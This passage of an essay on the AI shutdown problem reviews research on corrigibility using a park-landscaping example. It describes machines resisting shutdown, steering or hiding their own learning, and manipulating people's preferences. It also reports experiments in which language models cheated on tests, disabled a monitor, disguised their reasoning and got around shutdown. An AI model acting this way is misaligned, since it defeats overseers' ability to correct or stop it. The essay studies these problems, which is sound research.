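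Christiano also doubts that uncertainty addresses the worst dangers. People so obviously don't want to be murdered that a machine is very unlikely to kill everyone because it was unsure what they wanted. If it did kill everyone, it more likely knew what they wanted and was pursuing something else.

### What would each side have to show?

Alexander declined to judge between Russell and Yudkowsky but suggested that they disagree about whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. Carey's game shows that this is possible, since no order or evidence could change the faulty machine's choice. We can't infer from the game how likely this is, because Carey chose the 10% error rate as an illustration and nobody had measured it.

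Russell's side would have to produce a specific prior and a rule for interpreting behaviour, and show that they bring a machine close enough to human values before it stops learning. In the park, close enough means giving the owners more than the 0.6 they could achieve alone. A machine's own estimate can't establish this, because the machine that misread sarcasm also estimated 0.72. The evidence would have to come from a test that doesn't rely on the model being tested.

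Yudkowsky's side would have to show that the rules people might really use go badly wrong. The example of a prior that allows only three colours of paperclip doesn't show this, because nobody would choose that prior. His stronger claim, that every rule anyone can now state would end in disaster, needs an argument that also covers broad priors, and one good rule would refute it. The missing-feature simulations by Milli and colleagues are closer to a test than the paperclip story, but the features were random numbers and the game had no off switch.

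Like Shah, Vendrov thinks uncertainty moves the whole difficulty of alignment into the prior and the interpretation of evidence. Vendrov doesn't claim that uncertainty will work, and is unsure whether this move is progress or just replaces a hard problem with an impossible one.

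## Can the machine be kept from ever finishing its learning?

The landscaping machine resists shutdown because it expects to find out which landscape its owners want. If it could never find out, q would be no higher than c, and the machine might keep leaving the decision to the people who know. Arbital rejects this solution because the machine would have to believe that it can learn little about its goal by watching people, yet it defers to them because their behaviour reflects that goal.

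Suppose the owners, left to themselves, would landscape 60% of the park and would pick the right landscape with probability t. Leaving matters to them is worth h = 0.6t. The machine can also resist, watch which landscape they start on, and cover the whole park with it, which is worth q = t. If t is 1, h is 0.6 and q is 1. Lowering t to 0.7 reduces q to 0.7, but it also reduces h to 0.42, less than the 0.5 the machine could get by guessing. No value of t puts h above q, because the machine can always copy the owners' choice and carry it out with better tools.

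Behaviour would also be uninformative if the owners did the same thing whichever candidate was true. Suppose they turned 60% of the park into a marsh. If a marsh is worth 0.7 as much as a lake to people who want a lake, and 0.7 as much as a meadow to people who want a meadow, h would be 0.42. The machine would learn nothing from watching them, but it could turn the whole park into a marsh straight away, so c would be 0.7. Arbital claims only that if people can find something that suits every candidate fairly well, the machine can probably find something that suits them all better.

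Both calculations assume that the machine can watch people while it is running. If the owners revealed nothing until they had switched it off, q would stay at 0.5, with h at 0.6, and the machine would shut down. But the owners would have to hide that information from a machine with a strong reason to discover it.

### Doubt that no evidence can remove

Some doubt about what people want would remain after any amount of observation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function, which scores what she does, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour, including biased behaviour. An observer sees the behaviour but neither the reward function nor the planner.

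One of the park's owners waters the wildflowers every morning. There are at least three explanations:

- She wants flowers and acts sensibly.
- She wants the flowers dead, and always does whatever serves her aims worst.
- She doesn't care about flowers, and waters them out of habit.

We can extend each explanation to fit everything she would do in any situation, so observing her further can't tell us which is right. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any pattern of behaviour, given a suitable planner.

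Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do with this kind of problem, doesn't help here. If we measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies it, the second explanation is about as simple as the first, since it only reverses both the reward and the planner. The third is simple too, because it only copies the behaviour.

The explanation that people would accept is probably longer than the third, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects her. For example, Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. They argue only informally that this explanation is longer, and they call the claim a conjecture. Their result about opposite rewards doesn't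 depend on the conjecture, but it requires a reasonable choice of programming language.

A machine with this kind of doubt ends up valuing each outcome at a fixed average. Suppose it gives the three explanations probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. A park full of flowers is worth 1 under the first, −1 under the second and 0 under the third, so its average value is 0.5. Left to herself, the owner would plant flowers on 60% of the park, which is worth 0.3. The machine therefore does better by planting the whole park, and nothing it sees will change this. The 20% chance that she hates flowers gives it no reason to defer to her, because she would plant them in that case too.

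The potential harm is large. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that, whatever a machine in this position does, its loss under some reward function is at least half of the largest possible loss. They conclude that designers must add "normative assumptions" about which rewards are plausible and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about one another's mistakes. But assumptions that let the machine distinguish a gardener from an incompetent vandal also let it finish learning, which raises q again.

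Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, objects more broadly that no amount of data about what people choose can settle what they ought to want. Spizzirri adds that the machine in an assistance game can be uncertain about which utility function a person has, but not about whether she has one. If she doesn't, the machine will still average over its candidate functions and act on the result.

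### Goals that keep changing

Learning would also never end if people kept changing their minds. Suppose the owners' taste has a 10% chance each year of switching between a lake and a meadow, and the machine can convert the park cheaply. If it learned their taste perfectly and then stopped listening, it would have a 90% chance of being right after one year and a 60.5% chance after seven. Only in the eighth year would it do worse than the 0.6 they could manage alone. So it has a reason to ask them again from time to time, but not to let them switch it off, because then it couldn't respond the next time they changed their minds.

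In the model that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study, the whole sequence of the person's preferences is fixed before play begins, so the assistant can't affect it. A real assistant might be able to influence what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines this possibility.

In the paper's main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He rates this at −100 at first, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates it at +100 each time. If the system adds up his ratings as he gives them, and doing nothing is worth 0, it breaks even after two rounds and is 100 ahead after three. Its best plan over three or more rounds is therefore to convert him.

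Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible sets of preferences and a permanent change from one to the other. If people's average rating can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change. Similarly, persuading its owners to like lakes could be easier for the landscaping machine than growing a meadow on poor soil. The machine would have to stay on to persuade them, so the chance to influence people raises q.

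Judging everything by people's initial preferences doesn't solve the problem. If Bob started out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would try to keep him one, and would convert him again if he recovered. It could also push people away from the preferences it was serving. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. The system would make him a poet and keep him at it, although by then he would rate each turn at −10.

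Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose ratings count. Each can either lead to influence that people wouldn't want or make the system so cautious it often does nothing. The researchers assume the system already knows everyone's preferences and how these change, so better learning wouldn't remove the difficulty.

A machine can also have a reason to steer its own learning. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) imagines an agent that gives equal probability to two goals, baking cakes and killing people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It already knows that if it asks which goal is right, the answer will be cake. The agent chooses not to ask, because asking leads to one cake, worth 1, while staying undecided leads it to cause three deaths, which it values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

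The agent's own action affects which goal counts as right. To fix this, Armstrong requires that no action can change the expected probability of any candidate goal, even given some other fact about the world. An answer could still move the probability of cake from 50% to 0% or 100%, as long as the agent considered both outcomes equally likely beforehand. Such an agent gains nothing by steering the answer. But it then treats its goal as a fact that it can discover but can't alter, and Yudkowsky's argument is about that kind of machine.

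Later work tries to limit a system's influence on people's preferences or to sort good changes from bad ones. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes capping how far a system may shift a person's preferences, both in one step and in total over a period. The right baseline depends on the setting. For an educational system, it might be the influence of a human tutor rather than no influence. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reports that people's moral preferences are unstable over time and suggests that only some of the changes reflect real moral reasoning, so designers would need to know why a preference changed before deciding whether a machine should follow it.

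A cap would help protect the park's owners from manipulation. But their tastes would still change on their own, and the machine would still do better to stay on and keep listening. Developers could instead retrain it periodically, but Spizzirri argues that this only replaces one fixed target with a newer one. Between updates, the machine would have the usual reason to protect its current target.

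### Planning for the worst candidate

One of the eight rules that Carroll and colleagues compare gives every candidate a veto, so the system may do only what no candidate considers worse than inaction. In Bob's case this leaves only inaction, because Bob's original self would veto the conspiracy theories.

A less strict rule is to score each option by the lowest value any candidate gives it. If the candidates are a lake and a meadow, an all-lake park and an all-meadow park both score 0. The half-and-half park scores above 0 with all three kinds of returns, so this machine prefers the compromise to either extreme even when the frontier curves inward, unlike a machine that averages. With square returns, though, if it judges a coin toss between the two extremes beforehand, it prefers the toss to the compromise, because the toss raises each candidate's expected score from 0.25 to 0.5. It would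 then build whichever extreme the toss selected.

This rule doesn't necessarily make the machine defer. With constant returns, if the machine expects to be right 80% of the time whichever landscape the owners want, the worst-case values of c, h and q are still 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, so it resists as before.

The rule makes more difference when a candidate goal is improbable. If the machine gives a football ground a probability of one in a million, a plan that never considers one scores 0 in the worst case. The owners would build 60% of a football ground themselves, so leaving matters to them scores 0.6. The machine must therefore find a way to learn that works for all three goals, or shut down. The rule protects only goals on the machine's list, and the machine's behaviour can depend on very improbable ones. Including a goal under which resistance scores −10 could make it defer, but adding another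 under which shutdown scores −100 would make it resist.

If the machine reapplies the rule after each remark, it also has to decide when to drop a candidate. If it never drops one, it will turn half the park into a meadow even after the owners have asked for a lake a hundred times. If it drops candidates once they are improbable enough, it may eventually have only one left, and it will then be fully updated.

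Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, study an agent that drops improbable models of the world, rather than improbable goals. It keeps just enough of the most probable models to cover, say, 95% of its belief, then plans for the worst of them. It lets a mentor choose its next action when the mentor seems likely to do sufficiently better. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that, despite its pessimism, its probability of asking the mentor falls towards zero.

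However, they prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event of a given kind. If "the machine disables its off switch" is such an event, the agent would probably leave the switch alone even after it had stopped asking for help. This is stronger protection than uncertainty about the goal provides, but the agent is an idealisation that would generally take too much computation to run.

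Worst-case planning can also be reckless. The forum post *Knightian uncertainty* illustrates this with a game in which a player faces one of two boxes, doesn't know which, and must open one of its drawers.

| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,300 (average: $3) | Win $2 |
| Box 2 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,500 (average: $5) | Win $10 |

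If she applies the worst-case rule only to the choice of box, drawer A is worth at least $3 on average and drawer B at least $2. She therefore opens drawer A and almost certainly loses $1,000. A machine that planned for the worst-case goal but averaged over everything else could gamble in the same way. Making the machine pessimistic about everything isn't an obvious solution, because extreme pessimism did more harm than good in a 2003 study by Gaskett, which Cohen and Hutter cite.

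A reader of Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* asks whether an ordinary average could produce similar caution if designers gave a high prior to goals that treat nearly every outcome as a disaster. If the wrong landscape is worth −10 instead of 0, the landscaping machine has to expect to become more than 96% sure before it resists, up from 60%. If it is worth minus a billion, the machine's chance of error has to be below one in 2.5 billion, so it would need to hear about 270 remarks that are each right 60% of the time. The machine would do better to shut down if each remark used up half a percent of the park's value, but if listening used up none of that value, it would resist, hear all the remarks and start digging.

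### A machine that distrusts its own conclusions

Yudkowsky suggests changing what the machine believes about its own reasoning. Arbital describes an agent that sees itself the way its programmers do, as an incomplete design that may contain errors and that people outside it are trying to correct. Its doubts must extend to the process people specified for identifying its goal. The possible error must also be something that, in Arbital's words, "isn't just one more kind of uncertainty to be summed over".

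Yudkowsky objects that the machine would update on its own unreliability. The machine that took its sarcastic owners literally chose the right landscape only 16% of the time. If it learned this, it could reverse its conclusions and be right 84% of the time. It would then trust its conclusions again and have no reason to shut down. To keep deferring, it would have to expect to be wrong even after correcting for its expected errors.

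Yudkowsky compares this to a problem in decision theory. Arbital's *Death in Damascus* tells of a man who meets Death in that city. Death looks surprised and says, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo, where falling roof tiles kill him. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

In the dilemma based on this story, Death predicts people's choices extremely well and has told you that whichever city you choose will be the fatal one. If you decide to stay in Damascus, you have evidence that Damascus is fatal, so you want to leave for Aleppo. Once you decide to leave, you have evidence that Aleppo is fatal, so you want to stay. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which attributes the problem to a 1978 paper by Gibbard and Harper, calls the traditional solutions unstable.

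Yudkowsky wants the machine to be in a similar position. When it settles on a lake, it should believe that the lake is wrong, and if it switches to a meadow, it should believe that the meadow is wrong too. It can't correct the error by changing its answer, because the belief applies to whatever answer it reaches. Unlike the man in Damascus, it can escape by shutting down.

Whether the machine takes the way out depends on its decision theory. *Dicing with death* discusses a version by the philosopher Arif Ahmed in which you can pay a small fee to let a coin choose the city. Death can't predict the coin, so paying cuts your chance of dying from nearly 100% to 50%. But causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it would cause, seems to advise against paying. While you are undecided, you think each city has a 50% chance of being safe, so picking one yourself looks as good as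 using the coin and costs nothing.

The landscaping machine could make the same mistake. If its choices are always wrong and the owners could landscape 40% of the park by themselves, acting is worth 0 and shutting down is worth 0.4. But an undecided machine that followed causal decision theory would value each landscape at 0.5 and refuse to shut down. Evidential decision theory treats a choice as evidence about the world, so a machine that followed it would value both landscapes at 0 and shut down. Yudkowsky isn't sure that any decision theory yields reasoning designers could adapt for this purpose.

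It is also hard to see why the machine should hold such a belief. Death's prediction depends on where the man will go, but owners who want a lake want it whatever the machine concludes. The belief would be true if they wanted a football ground and the machine's list contained only lakes and meadows. But if the machine could find out what was missing, it would add a football ground to the list and build one. And if it always believed that its conclusions were wrong, it would shut down as soon as anyone switched it on. Yudkowsky therefore wants the machine to learn from people's attempt to shut it down that its reasoning has failed in a way it cannot repair.

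He offered this as a direction for formal research, and nobody seems to have published a worked-out version since. *Cheating Death in Damascus* proposes a new way to choose in such dilemmas, called functional decision theory, but the theory doesn't explain how a machine could learn, from seeing people run for the switch, that it would still be wrong after taking their reaction into account.

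## Which designs seek deference without relying on uncertainty?

The landscaping machine refuses to shut down because it expects 0.72 from staying on and learning, and only 0.6 from leaving the park to its owners. The proposals so far tried to reverse this comparison by changing what the machine believes about its goal. Other designs are meant to work even if the machine is certain of its goal. They change how it values a shutdown or stop it from comparing the two outcomes.

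### Paying the machine to stop

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI system at the first sign of defection. A very capable system could prevent this by taking control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. It would have no reason to do so if it didn't care whether the explosives went off.

A reward for shutting down could make a machine indifferent in this way. Soares and colleagues proved that a fixed reward can be too small or too large. The right amount in their simple model is the most the machine could score if nobody pressed the button. But this amount changes with the machine's prospects. If its digger broke down, the landscaping machine would expect to score less by working, and the reward set before the breakdown would give it a reason to get the button pressed.

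Armstrong therefore suggested a payment that adjusts itself. Arbital's *Utility indifference* defines it as the machine's best expected score from carrying on, minus its best expected score from shutting down. Suppose a separate utility function, which applies only after someone presses the button, gives the machine 0.10 for stopping safely. The payment is then 0.72 − 0.10 = 0.62:

- Nobody presses the button: 0.72
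- Somebody presses the button: 0.10 + 0.62 = 0.72

This machine no longer has a reason to resist shutdown and learn first. If it found a way to learn so well that staying on was worth 0.95, its compensation for shutting down would rise to 0.85, making shutdown worth 0.95 too. It would therefore gain nothing from the effort of locking the cabin that houses the switch.

Arbital reports Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein's objection that the machine also gains nothing by keeping the switch working. Suppose it deletes its shutdown code, so that pressing the button would cause a disaster worth −10. The utility added to compensate rises to 10.72, and the total is still 0.72. The machine would therefore delete the code to save even a trivial amount of work. It could avoid this mistake by judging the future with the amount added today, but its future self would use a different amount. It would then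 disapprove of its own later decisions and have a reason to interfere with them.

Armstrong's forum post *Indifference utility functions* gives a version for switching a machine from one utility function, u, to another, v. It assumes a small chance that someone presses the button and the change fails. The payment is

C = E(u, if the change fails) − E(v, if the change goes through),

where both averages are for cases in which someone has pressed the button. The machine then values a successful change as if it had failed. It has no reason to block the change, but also none to prepare for it, for example by parking its diggers somewhere safe.

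Another approach is to have the machine treat the chance of a button press as fixed, say at 25%, whatever it does. Arbital describes how this goes wrong when an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth. The machine takes control of the button and commits to pressing it only if the asteroid hits. Every future without a button press now has no asteroid strike, and the machine gives those futures a weight of 75%. It acts as if it had made the Earth safer, though the asteroid's path hasn't changed.

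Some simple learning systems are indifferent to interruption without any compensating reward. Armstrong and Laurent Orseau studied Q-learning, which values each situation by the best action available there. Interruptions don't teach such a system that the situation is bad, so it doesn't learn to avoid them. But their result is for agents that can't modify themselves, so it doesn't cover the case of the deleted shutdown code.

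Researchers first noticed the problem of fully updated deference while analysing historical-fact shutdown, which they were considering as a better alternative to utility indifference.

### No preference between long and short runs

*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* starts from the behaviour that people want. The agent should refuse to spend resources on either getting the shutdown button pressed or keeping it unpressed. Its choices would then show that it either values the two outcomes equally or has no preference between them.

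Having no preference between two options is different from valuing them equally. Suppose the landscaping machine could sow three or four hectares in a two-year run, and prefers four. If it valued a one-year run exactly as much as the three-hectare run, it would prefer the four-hectare run to the one-year run, and would accept some loss to avoid an early shutdown. If it has no preference between the one-year run and the three-hectare run, it may also have none between the one-year run and the four-hectare run. No utility function can describe these preferences, because the one-year run would need the same score as both two-year runs, even though the machine prefers one of those to the other.

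The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes building agents with this kind of gap in their preferences. As Thorstad explains it, the agent has preferences only between runs of the same length. Suppose that locking the cabin uses up 1% of the park and raises the chance of a two-year run from 10% to 90%. Whether the run lasts one year or two, the machine does slightly worse if it has locked the cabin, so it doesn't lock it.

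Learning more in its second year would make two-year runs better for an agent with incomplete preferences, but that gives the agent no reason to make those runs more likely. So it has no reason to resist in order to learn first, provided that resisting makes runs of every length somewhat worse. *The Veto Variable* therefore excludes such agents from its argument that human oversight is a disadvantage to almost any agent with a settled goal.

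Thorstad objects that this safety makes agents much less effective. Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others have trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds containing a button that delays shutdown. Their training rewards an agent for making each run length equally likely, and for collecting as many coins as it can in whatever time it has. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly. But if a short run yields 1 coin and a long one 100, such an agent averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent presses the button and gets 100. Thorstad compares it to someone who never pays their taxes because they reason that, whether or not they go to jail, they will be richer for not having paid.

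Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. It matters less if people control how long the machine runs, since they can get the 100 coins by leaving it on. But the machine also has to keep itself running, for example by recharging its batteries, and an agent that is indifferent to how long it runs may not do so.

Hudson (2026) raises a different objection in *Corrigibility Transformation*. When Thornley's agent compares long runs, it treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as certain. It may therefore prepare for that case, as long as the preparations don't make its short runs worse.

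### Would the agent fill in its missing preferences?

The forum post *Why Not Subagents?* argues that an agent with gaps in its preferences has a reason to fill them. Its example is two people, John and David, who share a pizza and change the topping only when both agree. They value three of the toppings as follows:

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| David | 1 | 2 | 3 |

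John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John refuses to trade mushroom for anchovy, and David refuses to trade anchovy for pepperoni. As a pair, they have no preference between anchovy and either of the other two.

They can do better by signing a contract before any offers arrive. John agrees to accept some swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David agrees to accept some from anchovy to pepperoni. They use random numbers to decide which, and set the odds so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. Suppose this moves 10% of their pizzas from mushroom to anchovy and another 10% from anchovy to pepperoni. Overall, pepperoni replaces mushroom 10% of the time, which is worth 0.1 to each of them.

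The post argues that any agent with such gaps in its preferences could make a similar improvement, judged by its original preferences, and would keep doing so until no gaps remained and it was maximising a utility function. It concludes that designers must either find a way around this argument or give up on using incomplete preferences for safety.

In the park, the three-hectare run corresponds to mushroom, the four-hectare run to pepperoni, and the one-year run to anchovy. Under the contract, the machine would sometimes choose the one-year run over three hectares, and sometimes choose four hectares over the one-year run. One-year runs would be as common as before, so the machine wouldn't avoid shutdown more often overall. But it would have a reason to prolong good runs and cut short poor ones. Since learning makes a long run good, the machine would resist shutdown when it expected to learn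 a lot.

A defender of Thornley's proposal can reply that the contract improves only the long runs. If signing it uses any of the machine's resources before the length of the run is settled, the short runs become slightly worse. An agent that compares only runs of the same length then has no clear reason to sign. The post also notes a gap in its own argument, which is that John and David ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign.

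However, the post points out that even if the agent doesn't plan it, designers trying to improve its performance could fill in its preferences, and so could the training process. The agent's trainers would have to keep rewarding it for having no preference about the length of its runs, as Cullen and colleagues did, even when longer runs would produce better results.

### Rewarding the machine as if it had refused

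Hudson's own design lets the machine refuse to shut down, but gives it no reason to do so. It takes almost any goal and changes it in three steps:

1. Let the machine refuse any shutdown or change of goal, at no cost. It then has no reason to pay for other ways of preventing one.
2. Reward each action, when the machine chooses it, with the total score that the original goal would expect if the machine took the action and refused all such requests. Give the machine no reason to care about later rewards.
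3. Pay this reward whether or not the machine actually refuses, and add a small bonus if it accepts.

Suppose the landscaping machine assigns a 50% probability to its owners asking it to shut down. Locking the cabin would reduce its utility by 0.02, and the bonus for accepting the request is 0.01.

| Plan | Value under the original goal | Reward after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Start work, refuse shutdown | 0.72 | 0.72 |
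| Start work, accept shutdown | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Lock the cabin first, refuse | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Lock the cabin first, accept | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Under its original goal, the machine would start work and refuse to stop, but after the change it starts work and accepts a shutdown. The 0.72 already includes the benefit of learning what the owners want, and the machine gets credit for that benefit even if they switch it off before it has learned anything, so it no longer gains by resisting shutdown in order to learn first.

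Hudson proves that the resulting machine accepts updates whatever its original goal was, as long as that goal didn't include its own survival as an end in itself. Hudson also proves that the machine does as well as before until someone requests an update, assuming that an action has the same effects whichever goal the machine has. Because the machine receives the reward before carrying out the action, it can't raise the reward by tampering with its goal afterwards.

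The machine has no reason to avoid preventing its shutdown if doing so wouldn't lower its utility. For example, it would be indifferent to hiding a copy of itself on another server under that condition. Hudson therefore asks designers to ensure that interfering with the off switch lowers the machine's utility at least slightly. An extended version penalises the machine for creating other agents that would resist correction, but this requires designers to be able to list the actions that would create them.

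The design also has the machine choose its actions as if nobody will ever stop it. It might take down a dam because it plans to build a better one next week, and the owners might switch it off before the new one is built. Hudson says the original goal can include a concern for safe shutdown. For this to work, the goal would have to penalise leaving the dam down even for a week, because the machine doesn't account for the possibility of being interrupted.

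### What the experiments found

Hudson first tested the design in two small grid worlds. In one, the agent had to cross squares that might trigger a legitimate or an illegitimate shutdown signal, and a separate button disabled each kind. Agents with Hudson's design usually disabled only the illegitimate signal, as intended. Agents trained in the ordinary way almost never did, and neither did agents that received extra rewards for updates or had no option to refuse them.

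In the other world, the agent earned rewards for picking fruit, ripe or unripe. Picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered an update that made the agent pick only ripe fruit. Large rewards for accepting updates worked about as well as Hudson's design overall, but they often led the agent to walk past ripe fruit in search of an update.

The third experiment used three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo. Each had to write code that passed a set of tests, and the only way to pass was to cheat. The prompt warned that a monitor would read the model's reasoning and shut the model down if it intended to cheat.

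| Average of the three models | Told to pass the tests | Also told it could disable the monitor | Given Hudson's version of the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated | 91.7% | 87.0% | 92.2% |
| Disabled the monitor | 0% | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Tried to disguise its reasoning | 16.2% | 17.3% | 0.1% |

Models with Hudson's version of the goal cheated as much as before, but they almost stopped trying to avoid being caught. This is the intended result, because the design leaves the original goal alone and removes only the reason to resist correction. But Hudson described the new goal in the prompt rather than training the models on it, so the experiment shows that they can follow such an instruction but not whether training would give them the goal.

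### Putting obedience first

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) keeps the uncertain machine of the off-switch game, but adds incomplete preferences and non-Archimedean utilities for cases where uncertainty isn't enough.

Another proof shows that a robot that learns from people's choices won't defer to an error-prone person unless it is unsure what she wants. In each of 1,000 simulations, a robot learned from 30 error-prone choices. It never deferred when it kept only its single best guess about the person's preferences, but sometimes did when it also tracked its uncertainty, even roughly.

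Benavoli and colleagues study incomplete preferences in people, rather than in the machine as Thornley does. Suppose one of the park's owners cares about both wildlife and access. Design A scores 8 for wildlife and 4 for access, and design B scores 5 and 7. If she has to choose when she gives wildlife 60% of the weight, A wins by 6.4 to 5.8. If she has to choose on another day, when she gives it 40%, B wins by 6.2 to 5.6. She hasn't made a mistake, but a robot that assumes she has a single utility function will see her as unreliable and so less worth deferring to. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if she can answer "I can't compare these", a robot never does better by bypassing her, provided she makes no real mistakes. They criticise the usual way of training language models on human preferences because it forces people to pick a winner.

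The third feature deals with shutdown itself. Suppose designers add a bonus of 10 for obeying an order to shut down. The landscaping machine gains only 0.12 by resisting in one park, so it obeys. But if it looked after 84 parks, it would gain 10.08 and disobey. Any finite bonus fails if the machine looks after enough parks. An infinite bonus fails too, because adding any park's value to infinity still gives infinity, so the machine couldn't tell which park was better.

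Benavoli and colleagues rank the two considerations lexically, so the machine first compares its options on whether they obey the order, and considers the park only to break ties. They prove that this ranking makes the machine shut down or stay on as told, while still choosing the better park whenever both options are equally obedient. They recommend building the ranking in rather than having the machine learn it, because if the training data didn't record whether people wanted the machine on or off at the time, it would learn whichever was more common.

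Once the owners have given the order, nothing the machine could learn would give it a reason to disobey. Before then, it still has a reason to convince them that all is well. It can obey perfectly whether or not the order comes, so the park determines which outcome it prefers, and it does better if the order never comes. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't dealt with time, and that an agent might accept a loss now so that it can manipulate the button later.

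Designers could try to rank "don't influence the order" first as well. But almost everything the machine does slightly affects whether the owners will want to stop it, so it would have to choose the action with the least influence, however bad this was for the park. In a similar example from the paper, a robot that ranks "do not kill" first may refuse to drive because every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident.

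### Learning to want correction

Paul Christiano doubts that uncertainty lets designers avoid the hard part of alignment. He has suggested that a machine could learn to do what its overseers would want it to do now, rather than pursue its own estimate of their long-term goals. People generally want a machine to keep them informed and to stop when told, so it would learn to do both. More evidence should then strengthen its deference, because it would show more clearly that people want a working off switch.

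Christiano also expects small errors to shrink over time, since a machine that mostly wants people to be able to correct it will help them find its remaining faults. Whether they shrink depends on the error. A machine that has learned to want its overseers' approval may get more of it by hiding its faults than by reporting them, and further learning would make it better at hiding them.

Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (June 2026) gives a reason to expect this kind of preference. Thornley's theorem assumes that an agent cares only about what happens after it interferes with its shutdown button, not about the interference itself. Thorstad thinks this assumption is implausible once someone has asked the agent to shut down. An agent that cares about human preferences has a reason not to ignore the request, even if the request is no evidence that carrying on is dangerous.

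In the park example, the machine would shut down if it counted ignoring a request to do so as a loss of more than 0.12. Because this penalty is finite, 84 parks would again require a much larger one. The machine would also need to value its owners' freedom to make the request. Otherwise, it could avoid the penalty by preventing them from making it.

Thornley has argued that it would be hard to train agents not to manipulate their shutdown buttons. Thorstad replies that designers would need to train this specific aversion only if agents were otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe after an urgent warning. An agent can be far from perfectly aligned without being that indifferent to people, just as Thorstad's dog sometimes disobeys him but won't eat him. This is a fair reply to the claim that catastrophe follows from the theorem alone. It doesn't show that trained agents will care enough about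 human preferences, but Thorstad's aim is to make those who predict catastrophe defend their assumptions.

Leading developers say they train their models to accept oversight. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, generally places not undermining human oversight above the models' other values, though it doesn't rank them as strictly as Benavoli and colleagues would. A model may object openly, but it may not lie, sabotage work or copy itself elsewhere to escape correction. Anthropic wants this priority to hold even if the model is confident in its own judgement, so it isn't meant to depend on uncertainty. OpenAI's Model Spec tells the company's models not to adopt self-preservation or avoiding shutdown as goals of their own.

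Tests of earlier models give mixed evidence on how well such training works. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the researchers added an instruction to the prompt to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over every other lowered its rate to 2%.

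Benavoli and colleagues also note that most of the models resisted more often when the instruction was in the system prompt, which developers usually intend to take precedence over what users write.

Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that three leading models stopped resisting shutdown altogether when the prompt explained how to comply. Thorstad takes this as a sign that the original instructions were unclear. But the models could gain only a few more solved maths problems by staying on, so these tests give little evidence about how a machine would behave if it expected to learn what people want and then do better without them.
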